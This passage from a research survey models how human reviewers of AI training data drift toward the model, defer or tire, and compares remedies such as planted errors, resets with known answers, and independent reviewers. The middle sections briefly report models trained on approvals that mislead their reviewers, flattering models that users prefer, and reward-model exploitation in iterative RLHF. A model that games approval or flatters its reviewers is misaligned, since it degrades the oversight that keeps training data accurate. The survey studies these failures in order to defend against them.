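Suppose the reviewer starts at 0, which is exactly right, and the model starts at 1. Both end at 0 if β = 0 and at 0.29 if β = 0.1. If β = 1, the reviewer adopts the model's view after one round of correction, and both stay at 0.8. The table shows the case of β = 0.1.

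| Round | Model, if the reviewer never moves | Model, β = 0.1 | Reviewer, β = 0.1 | Gap between them, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The drifting reviewer and the model eventually agree perfectly, but an error of 0.29 remains. They also converge faster than the model and a fixed reviewer would. After eight rounds they are 0.07 apart, compared with 0.17 for a fixed reviewer. A developer who judged reviewers by how well they agree with the model would choose the drifting one.

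The meeting point depends on whether the model's correction or the reviewer's drift is faster. In the earlier example, the reviewer who accepted half of the samples without looking only slowed the model's correction, and the model kept about 91% of its distance per round. When the reviewer also drifts, with β = 0.1, the same carelessness moves the meeting point from 0.29 to 0.50. Deference and drift are worse together than either alone would suggest.

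Reviewer drift also removes the loop's protection against later random shifts in the model. If an unlucky training sample shifts the model by 0.1, a fixed reviewer removes a fifth of the shift in each round until almost nothing is left. With β = 0.1, the reviewer moves part of the way toward the model, and both settle permanently about 0.03 from where they were. Now suppose random shifts, typically of size 0.1, occur in every round. After 100 rounds, the model and reviewer are typically 0.29 from where they would otherwise have been, and this distance keeps growing with the square root of the number of rounds. A fixed reviewer would typically hold the model within about 0.17 of the truth, however long the loop ran.

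A small, constant push in one direction does more harm. If training shifts the model by 0.01 in the same direction every round, a fixed reviewer holds the error at 0.05. If the reviewer drifts toward the model with β = 0.1, both keep moving indefinitely, by 0.29 every 100 rounds.

### When the drift helps

Under the same formula, drift helps when the model is closer to the truth than the reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer starts at 0.5 and the model at 0.1. A fixed reviewer would bring the model to 0.5. With β = 0.1 they meet at 0.39, and with β = 1 at 0.18. The loop still makes the model worse, but by less than it would with a fixed reviewer. Merali's participants might have done better if their judgement had drifted further toward the model.

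If the truth lies between the reviewer's and the model's starting views, the view they converge on can be more accurate than either. When β = 0.1, that view is a weighted average, with 71% of the weight on the reviewer's and 29% on the model's, so a reviewer at −0.3 and a model at 1 meet at 0.07. A reviewer who learns from a model is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, but can no longer serve as an independent check.

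Reference data change the outcome. Suppose accurate real data make up 10% of every round's training set (β = 0.1). A reviewer fixed at 0.5 would hold the model at 0.32 indefinitely. If the reviewer instead drifts toward the model, both end at 0, because the real data correct the model and the model then corrects the reviewer. This correction is slow, with the shared error halving only about every 23 rounds, and it works only if the real data cover the question on which the two are wrong. Even so, much of the argument depends on the fourth premise.

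### Preferences that follow the output

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that people's preferences stay the same while the model's output changes. Wei and colleagues let the preferences move too. They divide the output into a finite number of kinds, such as pictures of cats or of ships, and describe each kind x by a list of features, φ(x). A list of weights over the same features, w, represents the users' current taste. The reward of x is the sum of its features multiplied by the users' weights, so a close match gets a high reward. Users choose among K samples by Ferbach and colleagues' rule, with the reward multiplied by a number τ that sets how sharply they choose. Then two updates take place:

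p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_t(x) × H_t(x)

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) × w_t + β × φ̄(p_{t+1})

Here p_t(x) is the share of kind x in the model's output in round t, p_ref(x) is its share in the reference data, and η is the share of the training data that is synthetic. H_t(x) is the factor by which users' choices multiply kind x. When K is very large, H_t(x) equals e^(τ × reward) divided by the average of that quantity over the model's output. In the second line, taste moves a share β of the way toward φ̄(p), the average of the features in the model's current output.

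The preference update has the same form as the reviewer's step in the illustration above, but the model update does not. In the illustration, the model stops changing when it matches the reviewer. In this loop, selection keeps increasing the share of whatever users like most, so even a mild preference can lead the model to produce only that kind of output, and users' preferences then shift toward it.

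Wei and colleagues first analyse the loop without reference data (η = 1). They show that the model's output stays unchanged under a given taste only if everything it still produces has the same reward (Theorem 3.2). Every kind of output therefore has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that kind and the users' taste matches it exactly. If the loop starts close enough to one of these equilibria, it converges to it, and the share of all other kinds shrinks by at least a constant factor per round (Theorem 3.3). Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". It fails only if another kind has identical features, because users' choices then cannot separate the two.

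"Close enough" is a strong condition. If the kinds have no features in common, K is very large and τ = 5, the theorem requires the winner to make up more than 87.5% of the output at the start, and users must already prefer it almost exclusively. Wei and colleagues also claim, less formally, that anything users currently like even slightly more will eventually dominate. That holds when taste is fixed, but their equations give exceptions when it changes. One example has two kinds, A and B, with τ = 5 and very large K. Users start with a weight of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, but only 5% of the model's initial output is A. The table shows the share of A under three drift rates.

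| Round | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 28% | 23% | 19% |
| 3 | 51% | 36% | 22% |
| 5 | 89% | 59% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99% | 98% | under 0.1% |

With β = 0.1, users see so much of B that they come to prefer it before selection has made A common, so they end up content with the kind they originally liked less. Which kind wins depends on which was common at the start, which users originally liked, and how fast their taste adapts.

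### Airplanes, cats and reference data

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, the photographs that Ferbach and colleagues also used. In each of 20 rounds, a pretrained image generator produced 10,000 candidates, a formula standing in for users selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained further on 5,000 images, some selected and some real. Each image's features were the probabilities a classifier assigned to the ten classes. The drift rate was 0.01.

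When the simulated users began with a pure preference for airplanes and the loop used no real images, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. When the users began with a preference for cats, the output became mostly cats. When real images, spread evenly over the classes, made up 90% of every training set, the output stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, whichever preference the users started with. Intermediate shares of real images gave results between these extremes, and with half real images, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. The researchers ran most settings only once, but three repeated runs of one setting gave consistent results. A second type of image generator also shifted toward airplanes, but more slowly, reaching about 60% after ten rounds.

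These runs are weak evidence about the effect of drift. At a rate of 0.01, users' taste could move at most 18% of the way toward the output in 20 rounds. Users also started out wanting only airplanes, so a loop with fixed taste would have produced airplanes too. Raising β to 0.3 slowed the convergence, because the users' taste first moved toward the mixed output and weakened the selection. The experiment confirms that selection narrows the output and that real data keep it varied, but it does not test the case in the table above, where drift changes the winner.

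Theorem 3.9 covers loops with reference data. If

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

then each round is a contraction for the model and the users' taste together. There is a single equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. The constants come from worst-case estimates and are enormous. With τ = 5, as in the experiments, the condition allows about one synthetic sample in ten billion, whereas the experiment used one in ten. Even if users chose at random (τ = 0), it would require synthetic data to be less than a sixth of the total.

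The true threshold allows much more synthetic data. For two kinds with no features in common, an evenly split reference set, τ = 5 and very large K, the equations can be solved directly. There is one equilibrium as long as synthetic data make up no more than two sevenths (about 29%) of each round. At 50% there are two stable equilibria, each with one kind at about 73% of the output, and the outcome depends on the starting point. In this case, using half reference data therefore prevents a monopoly, but a kind with an early advantage can still keep it.

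### Choosing reference data cheaply

Reference data cost money, and rare kinds usually cost more. Wei and colleagues therefore ask for the cheapest reference set that keeps chosen kinds above a minimum share. Finding the equilibrium for every candidate set would be slow, so they use a condition that they can check without it. If the kinds have no features in common, a kind stays above a share θ whenever

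its share of the reference data ≥ θ/(1 − η)

This is the same kind of floor that real data gave Ferbach and colleagues' loop, so it does not depend on the severe condition in Theorem 3.9. For each value of η, finding the cheapest set that satisfies the condition is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The method tries a range of values and keeps the cheapest result.

In their test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to stay above 8%. Each image of one of these was assigned a cost of between 25 and 30 units, compared with 1 for an airplane or a car. Simulated users again began with a preference for airplanes.

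| Reference set | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Shares of the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| Even over all classes | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| Chosen by the method | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The method met the target at a third less cost than the even set that also met it, mostly by not buying images of unneeded classes. Keeping four classes above 8% of 5,000 images takes 400 images of each, whatever the synthetic share, and those 1,600 images cost 44,000. The remaining 43 units were spent on images of cars. The chosen set contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing stopped those classes from disappearing. A designer who uses this method has to know in advance which classes are worth keeping.

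All of this concerns taste. No picture in the experiment is right or wrong, and the only loss is of variety. The equations could also describe competing answers to a factual question, one of which is true. Lock-in would then mean that the model and its reviewers settle on whichever answer had the early advantage, and reference data would help only if they contained the true answer. Wei and colleagues did not test this. They also treat all users as one average person. A team of reviewers who drift at different speeds would start to disagree, which might warn of the drift.

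### Training on a tired reviewer's approvals

Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which the reviewer's standard stays the same but their attention weakens. People who supervise AI agents must approve one step after another, and after a while they stop looking closely. A tired supervisor might approve a plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one would question it. If developers count careless approvals as success along with careful ones, training favours whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions, and plans simple enough to skim. This makes careful checking even harder, so the next round of approvals is less reliable.

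This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the approval they measure differs from what they want, which is correct work that someone has examined. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred flattering models to less flattering ones and trusted them more. They use it to answer the objection that training on human feedback will eventually remove the need for supervision. That objection assumes people give low ratings to output that weakens their own judgement, but users often like such output.

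Their paper is a position paper, and they call the loop "potential". Wen and colleagues measured part of it, finding that training for approval raised their reviewers' false acceptance rate. In the illustration, training for approval is a small push each round toward errors that reviewers miss. With a push of 0.01, a fixed and attentive reviewer holds the error at 0.05, and a fatigued one who accepts half the samples unchecked holds it at about 0.11. If the second reviewer's standard also drifts toward the model at β = 0.1, the model and the standard move together by about 0.5 every 100 rounds, and the error grows without limit.

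### A stand-in that the model can shift

An automated reviewer's judgement can drift too. RLHF usually trains the main model against a reward model, a second model that predicts people's ratings. In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on people's judgements of the main model's latest outputs, so the main model's behaviour affects the reward model's training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop while keeping the human preference fixed.

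They show that if training took account of the reward model's future versions, it would maximise a score with two parts:

effective reward = current reward + effect of the output on the reward model's future rewards

Standard training uses only the current reward. In a simplified version, the missing part is

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where r is the reward model's score for an output, U is its true value to people, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly retraining on that output would change its score. Suppose the reward model gives an answer 8 although people value it at 5, and the sensitivity is 0.5. The correction subtracts 1.5, which leaves 6.5, so an answer that deserves its score of 7 now wins. Without the correction, training rewards the overrated answer for as long as the error lasts.

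Retraining ought to fix such errors, because people then rate the overrated answers and the reward model learns from those ratings. Gauthier and colleagues found that retraining is least reliable at this when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. In a simulation with a known best answer, standard training first approached that answer and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Standard training worked substantially better when the reward model had more capacity.

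They then tested the correction on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, over 500 iterations. A frozen copy of a model of the same size supplied all the preferences in place of people. Another model compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A version of the correction that used the frozen model's true preferences beat standard training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. This comparison favours the correction, because standard training did not have that information when choosing answers. A version without it, which estimated the error from changes between successive reward models, won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The test compared only the final models, so it does not show whether the standard one had declined during training.

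Even if human reviewers' judgement never changes, the loop can lose some of the information they supply, because that information reaches the model through a stand-in that the model influences. A reviewer whose judgement drifts would add a second source of error, in the ratings themselves.

### Human ability, data and models in one system

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, try to describe the loop at the scale of a whole society. They use three quantities: human cognitive capacity H, the quality of the shared data Q, and model capability M. The share of thinking that people hand over to AI is u. The rates of change are

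dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

The letters a to f are positive constants. A is the amount of AI-generated content, which grows with u × M, and S is the amount of synthetic training data, which grows with A. r_H, r_Q and r_M stand for outside help, such as education, careful selection of data, and better model designs. People who think for themselves keep up their ability, able people produce good data, and good data make good models, but AI-generated content lowers the quality of the data and then of the models trained on it.

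In simulations by Wu and colleagues, human ability, data quality and model capability all grow when people delegate little to the model. With moderate delegation, all three settle at a steady state. With heavy delegation, human ability and data quality fall, and the model stalls at a poor, uniform level. Wu and colleagues also claim that the system switches abruptly from growth to decline when u passes a critical value.

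The equations do not support that last claim. With u fixed, they are linear and have exactly one steady state, which is stable for any u above zero, so there is no second state to switch to. The steady levels change smoothly as u rises. Without outside help, human capacity settles at a(1 − u)/(bu). If a and b are equal, that is 4 when u = 0.2, 1 when u = 0.5 and 0.25 when u = 0.8. Wu and colleagues place their critical value where the data-quality curve bends most. The growth they describe at low u is a long approach to a high steady state.

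The loop is also incomplete because the equation for H contains neither Q nor M, so a better or worse model has no effect on people unless u changes with it. Letting u rise with M would be natural, since people probably hand over more to better models, and the system could then have sudden switches. Wu and colleagues present their equations as a conceptual model and say they have not validated it.

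Their predictions are more useful than their equations. They expect human writing to become less varied as people rely more on AI, and rare patterns to disappear from the shared data. They also expect models to keep scoring well on familiar material while getting worse on unfamiliar material. These predictions rest on the expectation that models will resemble human writing more closely while moving further from the facts. The illustration at the start of this section also ends with perfect agreement and a remaining error.

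### Which links researchers have observed together

The study that comes closest to measuring the whole loop tests models rather than people. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to review scientific papers, using a machine learning conference's official reviews from 2018 to 2023. That model then reviewed the conference's 2024 papers. The researchers trained four successors on those papers, with AI-written reviews making up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the training data, and had each successor review the same 2,000 held-out papers.

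The successor trained entirely on AI-written reviews gave a narrower range of ratings than the one trained on official reviews. It gave a 6 to 40.0% of papers, compared with 33.4%, and a 3 to only 11.2%, compared with 20.1%. Its three independent reviews of the same paper were about 11% more similar on a measure of similarity in meaning. Its recommendations also matched the official ones slightly less often, 72.5% against 74.6%. Lower-rated papers increasingly received a 5 or a 6, which would raise the false acceptance rate in a training loop.

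Some of this is ordinary self-consuming training applied to reviews. It matters here because the reviewers are copying a standard of judgement, and a single round of training made that standard more lenient and more uniform. In a second round, the change was larger for reviewers whose predecessors had trained on AI-written reviews, but only if their own training data also contained such reviews. When trained only on official reviews, the two groups were about equally varied.

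The table sets out which parts of the loop each study contains.

| Study | Who judges | Does the judge's standard move? | Do the verdicts train the next model? | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased advice on cell images | People | Yes, toward the advice | No | None |
| Wen and colleagues | People | Not measured | Yes, through an automatic stand-in | One |
| Wei and colleagues | A formula | Yes, by assumption | Yes | 20 |
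| Gauthier and colleagues | A frozen model, through a reward model | Only the reward model changes | Yes | 500 |
| Ho and colleagues | A language model | Yes | Yes, but the next model is another reviewer | Two |

In the full cycle, reviewers' standards shift and their verdicts train the next model. These studies examine that cycle only in equations and in simulations that replace the reviewer with a formula or another model. Researchers have observed each link separately, and they have also observed approvals changing a model that then misleads the people who judge it. None of these studies measured β for a human reviewer, so the meeting point of 0.29 could be far too high or too low for any real team.

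## Ways to keep human checking independent, and their costs

A remedy for failing human review must do at least one of two things. It can restore discrimination, so that reviewers again accept correct samples much more often than wrong ones. Or it can tie the reviewers' standard to something outside the loop, such as a laboratory result or an answer key that people wrote without a model's help.

Closer attention alone does not undo a reviewer's drift. In the earlier illustration, making a careless reviewer attentive lowers the final error only from 0.50 to 0.29.

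A reset can remove the rest. With the same rates as before (the model keeps 80% of its distance and β = 0.1), suppose the reviewer also works through some cases with known answers, which moves their standard a share c of the way back to the truth. Since the truth is at 0, the reviewer's step becomes

new reviewer = (1 − c) × [reviewer + β × (new model − reviewer)]

With c = 5%, the error halves about every 20 rounds, falling toward zero. The table shows the model's error when the reviewer starts at 0 and the model at 1.

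| Share reset per round | Rounds to halve the error | Error after 20 rounds | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 97 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Any reset above zero eventually brings the reviewer and the model to the truth, because that is the only point where both stop changing. But a smaller reset takes longer. If a developer retrains once a month, halving the error takes 20 months with a 5% reset and eight years with a 1% reset.

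If training also shifts the model by 0.01 in the same direction every round, the error settles at about 0.15 with a 5% reset and about 0.55 with a 1% reset, compared with 0.05 with a reviewer who never drifts. If the known answers are off by 0.1, both the reviewer and the model end up off by 0.1.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who must commit to a verdict before seeing the model's cannot simply adopt it. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI advice more than explanations of the advice did, but mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

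Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested whether people produce better training data if they write their own reply before seeing a language model's suggestion. Thirty-four employees of a large company each answered eight questions about topics such as leave and health insurance, with a reference document and a suggested reply. Half of the suggestions were wrong. One group had to write their own reply first on some of the tasks. This did not significantly improve the quality of the data or reduce the harm from wrong suggestions, and participants disliked the extra work. On tasks without this requirement, the same group used the model's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in a group with a different aid. The researchers suspect that people were saving effort, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

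There may have been little over-reliance to remove. Participants used some of the model's text in 92% of the tasks where it was right and in only 13% where it was wrong. They could also change their minds after seeing the suggestion. One person first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw a wrong suggestion and submitted a version of it.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, avoid that problem by never showing people the AI system's answer. A person and the system judge each case separately. If they agree, the verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person, also unaided, decides. The researchers simulated this with recorded judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and news headlines. The method outperformed the usual arrangement, in which the system advises and a person decides, on every dataset and by 4.45 percentage points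 overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

This result is less favourable for filtering than it looks. The method did 10.4 points better than the usual arrangement when the AI system was right, but 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. The second person rejected the system's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice that contradicted their own view kept that view 80% of the time. The method did better overall because the system was right in 77% of cases. A filter is most needed on questions that the model usually gets wrong, and if those two differences stayed the same, the method would do worse than the usual arrangement when the system was right in fewer than about 53% of cases.

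A training team can save the cost of the second person by dropping the cases where the first person and the model disagree. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model is right 77% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 61% of the questions, and about 11% of the agreed answers are wrong. If a second person of equal skill settles the disagreements, the team keeps every question, but 19% of the answers are wrong. Dropping disagreements shifts the data toward easy questions, and shared errors raise both error rates.

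### Planting known errors

A team can slip samples with known faults into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. This estimates the false acceptance rate directly, regardless of the model's own error rate. It may also make reviewers more alert, because people tend to miss things that rarely occur.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Small studies found larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated.

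The same thing could happen to reviewers as a model improves and its faults become rarer. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability from their readiness to reject. It measures ability as

d′ = z(φ) − z(ψ)

where z turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. The attentive reviewer, with φ = 0.90 and ψ = 0.20, has a d′ of 2.12. With the same d′ but more reluctance to reject, this reviewer would accept 97% of correct samples and 40% of wrong ones. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the wrong share of the accepted data rises from 2.4% to 4.4%.

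*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted targets on young volunteers who searched artificial images for tumour-like shapes. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained a target. In one arrangement, two people read each image independently. In the other, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, with feedback on those. The planted targets led people to catch more of the targets in the ordinary images but also to raise more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from images without them stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. A training team might judge the result differently, since it can usually replace a wrongly rejected sample by generating another.

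*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by another team to reduce missed targets. Only short bursts of target-rich images with feedback helped, and they again increased false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so anyone using this method would have to keep planting errors for checkers to find.

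Even experts can do badly on planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so φ was 0.90, ψ was 0.56 and J was 0.34. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest.

The main weakness is that the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback leaves behind errors that people do not notice. Reviewers could therefore keep catching the planted errors while accepting more of the model's own. Planting real model mistakes that later evidence exposed would make a better test. Reviewing 50 planted samples per 1,000 takes only about 5% of the reviewers' time, but someone also has to write and verify the samples, and remove them before training.

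### Regular work without AI

Unaided work gives reviewers practice and time away from the model's influence. If it halved the drift rate to 0.05, the meeting point in the illustration would fall from 0.29 to 0.17. It would stay above zero because practice without known answers does not correct a standard that has already moved.

Some of the best evidence comes from other professions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did, though this is only a correlation. United States regulators require recent practice. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty, and must also pass a yearly operating test. An airline pilot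 needs three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days. Practice rules also require records. In 2016, government auditors found that the aviation regulator, which had encouraged manual flying, was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did it.

Hümmer and colleagues recommend alternating periods of work with and without AI, but they did not test this. How much practice people need probably depends on the job. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a forgetting rate to evidence from four fields, and the highest rate was about 25 times the lowest.

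Changing the kind of help may work as well as removing it. The same paper cites an experiment in which students who practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later unaided exam, while a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no decline. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) reports up to seven times larger gains in unaided skill when a driving simulator's assistance guided learners toward situations they could learn from. Its two trials had 60 learners in total.

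It is also disputed how much skill loss practice would prevent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists three objections to the colonoscopy study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, and secondary measures such as adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly. A team that sets aside a tenth of its reviewers' hours for unaided work therefore gives up that time without knowing how much skill loss it will prevent.

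### Feedback from real outcomes

Reviewers can learn that a verdict was wrong from a program crash, a biopsy result or a failed forecast, without anyone consulting the model. This is the most direct form of the reset, but a rejected program never runs, so reviewers learn about some of their false acceptances and almost none of their false rejections.

Frequent feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward reporting nothing when feedback came after every image, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. A reviewer who hears every day that the accepted samples turned out fine might become more willing to accept the next one. Feedback after each block of images did not show this effect, but that evidence comes from a single publication. A set of cases with many known faults is probably a better way to reset reviewers than a running report of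 ordinary outcomes.

When outcomes are known, an employer can also pay checkers for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but most of the drop in willingness to withhold judgement remained.

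Outcomes take little effort to collect when they show up in ordinary use, as they do with software. But they often arrive only after the model has gone through several more rounds of training, and for summaries and advice they may never arrive.

### Reviewers who never use the model

People who never see the model's output have a drift rate of zero, at least from their work. Suppose they supply a quarter of the verdicts, their standard is right, and the model moves toward the average standard of the whole team. In the illustration, the error then halves every 37 rounds as it approaches zero. If they supply half of the verdicts, it halves every 17 rounds. The other reviewers improve too, because the model they follow is moving toward the right standard. If the independent reviewers' standard is wrong, the model and the other reviewers end up with the same error.

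Human checkers are less accurate without the model's help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases without help did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement they checked. People who worked with the assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. A ban on AI help would also be hard to enforce, since annotators can consult a chatbot at home and everyone reads text that models wrote.

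Independent reviewers are therefore probably more useful as a small panel that settles disputes and checks the others. Berger and colleagues' simulations support this. Their method beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 percentage points when the second person was among the best performers, but did worse than AI advice by 1 to 3.3 points when that person was among the worst.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that lists possible flaws in a sample and leaves the verdict to a person. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw a model's criticisms of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. With that gain, a reviewer who caught 40% of flaws would catch 60%. The tasks were fairly simple, and the gain may be smaller on work that needs expert knowledge.

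Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Using several systems helps, but people may still have to look for what is missing. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the study does not show how much time people would spend checking them.

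How the critic presents its findings affects how much people rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people rating text relied too much on an assistant that showed its overall judgement along with its reasoning or its confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Giving people sub-questions without the model's answers avoided this pattern, but on questions the model got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its answers.

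Critics can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of what an AI agent had assumed and done. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Shared errors limit all of these methods, since a critic that learned from the same text as the generator may miss the generator's misconceptions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to describe how a more capable AI system can make a team less accurate when its evidence overlaps with the person's and the person treats the two as separate. For example, if a reviewer and a critic both learned a wrong date from the same encyclopedia, their agreement adds no evidence for the date, but the reviewer will feel more certain of it.

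### When it pays to preserve the skill

Gan and Gan ask how much checking skill an organisation should maintain when an automated checker does most of the work. They define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without that checker. In their model, the squares of d′ from independent sources add up:

d′² = baseline + K + checker

The baseline is what people without special training can detect, K is the capacity that training and practice have built, and the last term is the checker's own contribution. Capacity decays unless people renew it:

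next K = q × K + new practice and training

where q is the share that survives each period, 0.85 in their main example. The attentive reviewer has a d′² of about 4.5. With Gan and Gan's baseline of 0.25 and no practice, K falls from 4.26 to 2.22 in four periods. If the reviewer still accepts 90% of correct samples, the share of wrong ones accepted rises from 20% to about 39%.

The organisation in their model chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. It knows that skill decays and that the checker sometimes fails. The table shows how three such organisations perform when people may reject 5% of correct work.

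| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so extra human skill is worth less while the checker works. The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice, and its people are the least prepared when the checker fails. Skipping practice is still reasonable if the goal is a low average cost. Over the long run, this organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker.

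Preserving skill is more worthwhile when failures last longer and when the organisation bears more of the harm. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm, its people catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. A rule that people must always be able to catch at least half of the errors would cost the organisation with the best checker about 15% more than its cheapest plan, and would cost the other two nothing extra. Promising to retrain people later is not enough. If training takes four periods to have an effect and 10% of capacity disappears per period, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the capacity it needs.

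Gan and Gan's main result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. But some tools make expertise more valuable, and if a person and a checker make the same mistakes, their contributions do not simply add up. Gan and Gan chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Their model also leaves out drift in the reviewer's standard.

A missed error can enter the training data and reappear in later generations, so each miss may do more harm than in an ordinary business. This favours keeping more human skill in reserve. But a training team can usually stop the loop until the checker works again, and Gan and Gan accept that the required reserve can be zero when an organisation can safely wait. The harder case is a failure that nobody notices, for instance when the model starts producing a kind of work that the checker does not cover.

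### Figures a training team could track

A team can track the acceptance rate without extra work, but a rise could mean either that reviewers have become careless or that the model has improved. To distinguish the two, the team can plant known errors and measure the share that reviewers catch. It also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 20, the margin is about 18 points, which is too wide to detect most declines.

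Measuring agreement with outside reviewers means having people who do not use the model judge some of the same samples without seeing the first verdict. The samples must include enough faults for agreement to be informative, because two reviewers who each accept 95% of samples at random will agree about 90% of the time.

| Figure | Reviewer defers | Reviewer loses skill | Reviewer drifts toward the model | Model improves |
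|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Rises | Rises or falls | Rises | Rises |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Falls | Falls | Falls only for errors the reviewer now accepts | Steady, unless rare faults make the reviewer reluctant to reject |
| Agreement with outside reviewers | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady or rises |

Agreement with the model is a poor measure. In filtering, agreement is just the acceptance rate. In labelling, where people and the model each give an answer, it is highest when the reviewer has drifted furthest, as in the illustration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar objection to measuring reliance in experiments by how often people match an AI system, because a match does not show whether the person was right or how the advice affected them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the way advice was presented affected how often people followed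 it but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

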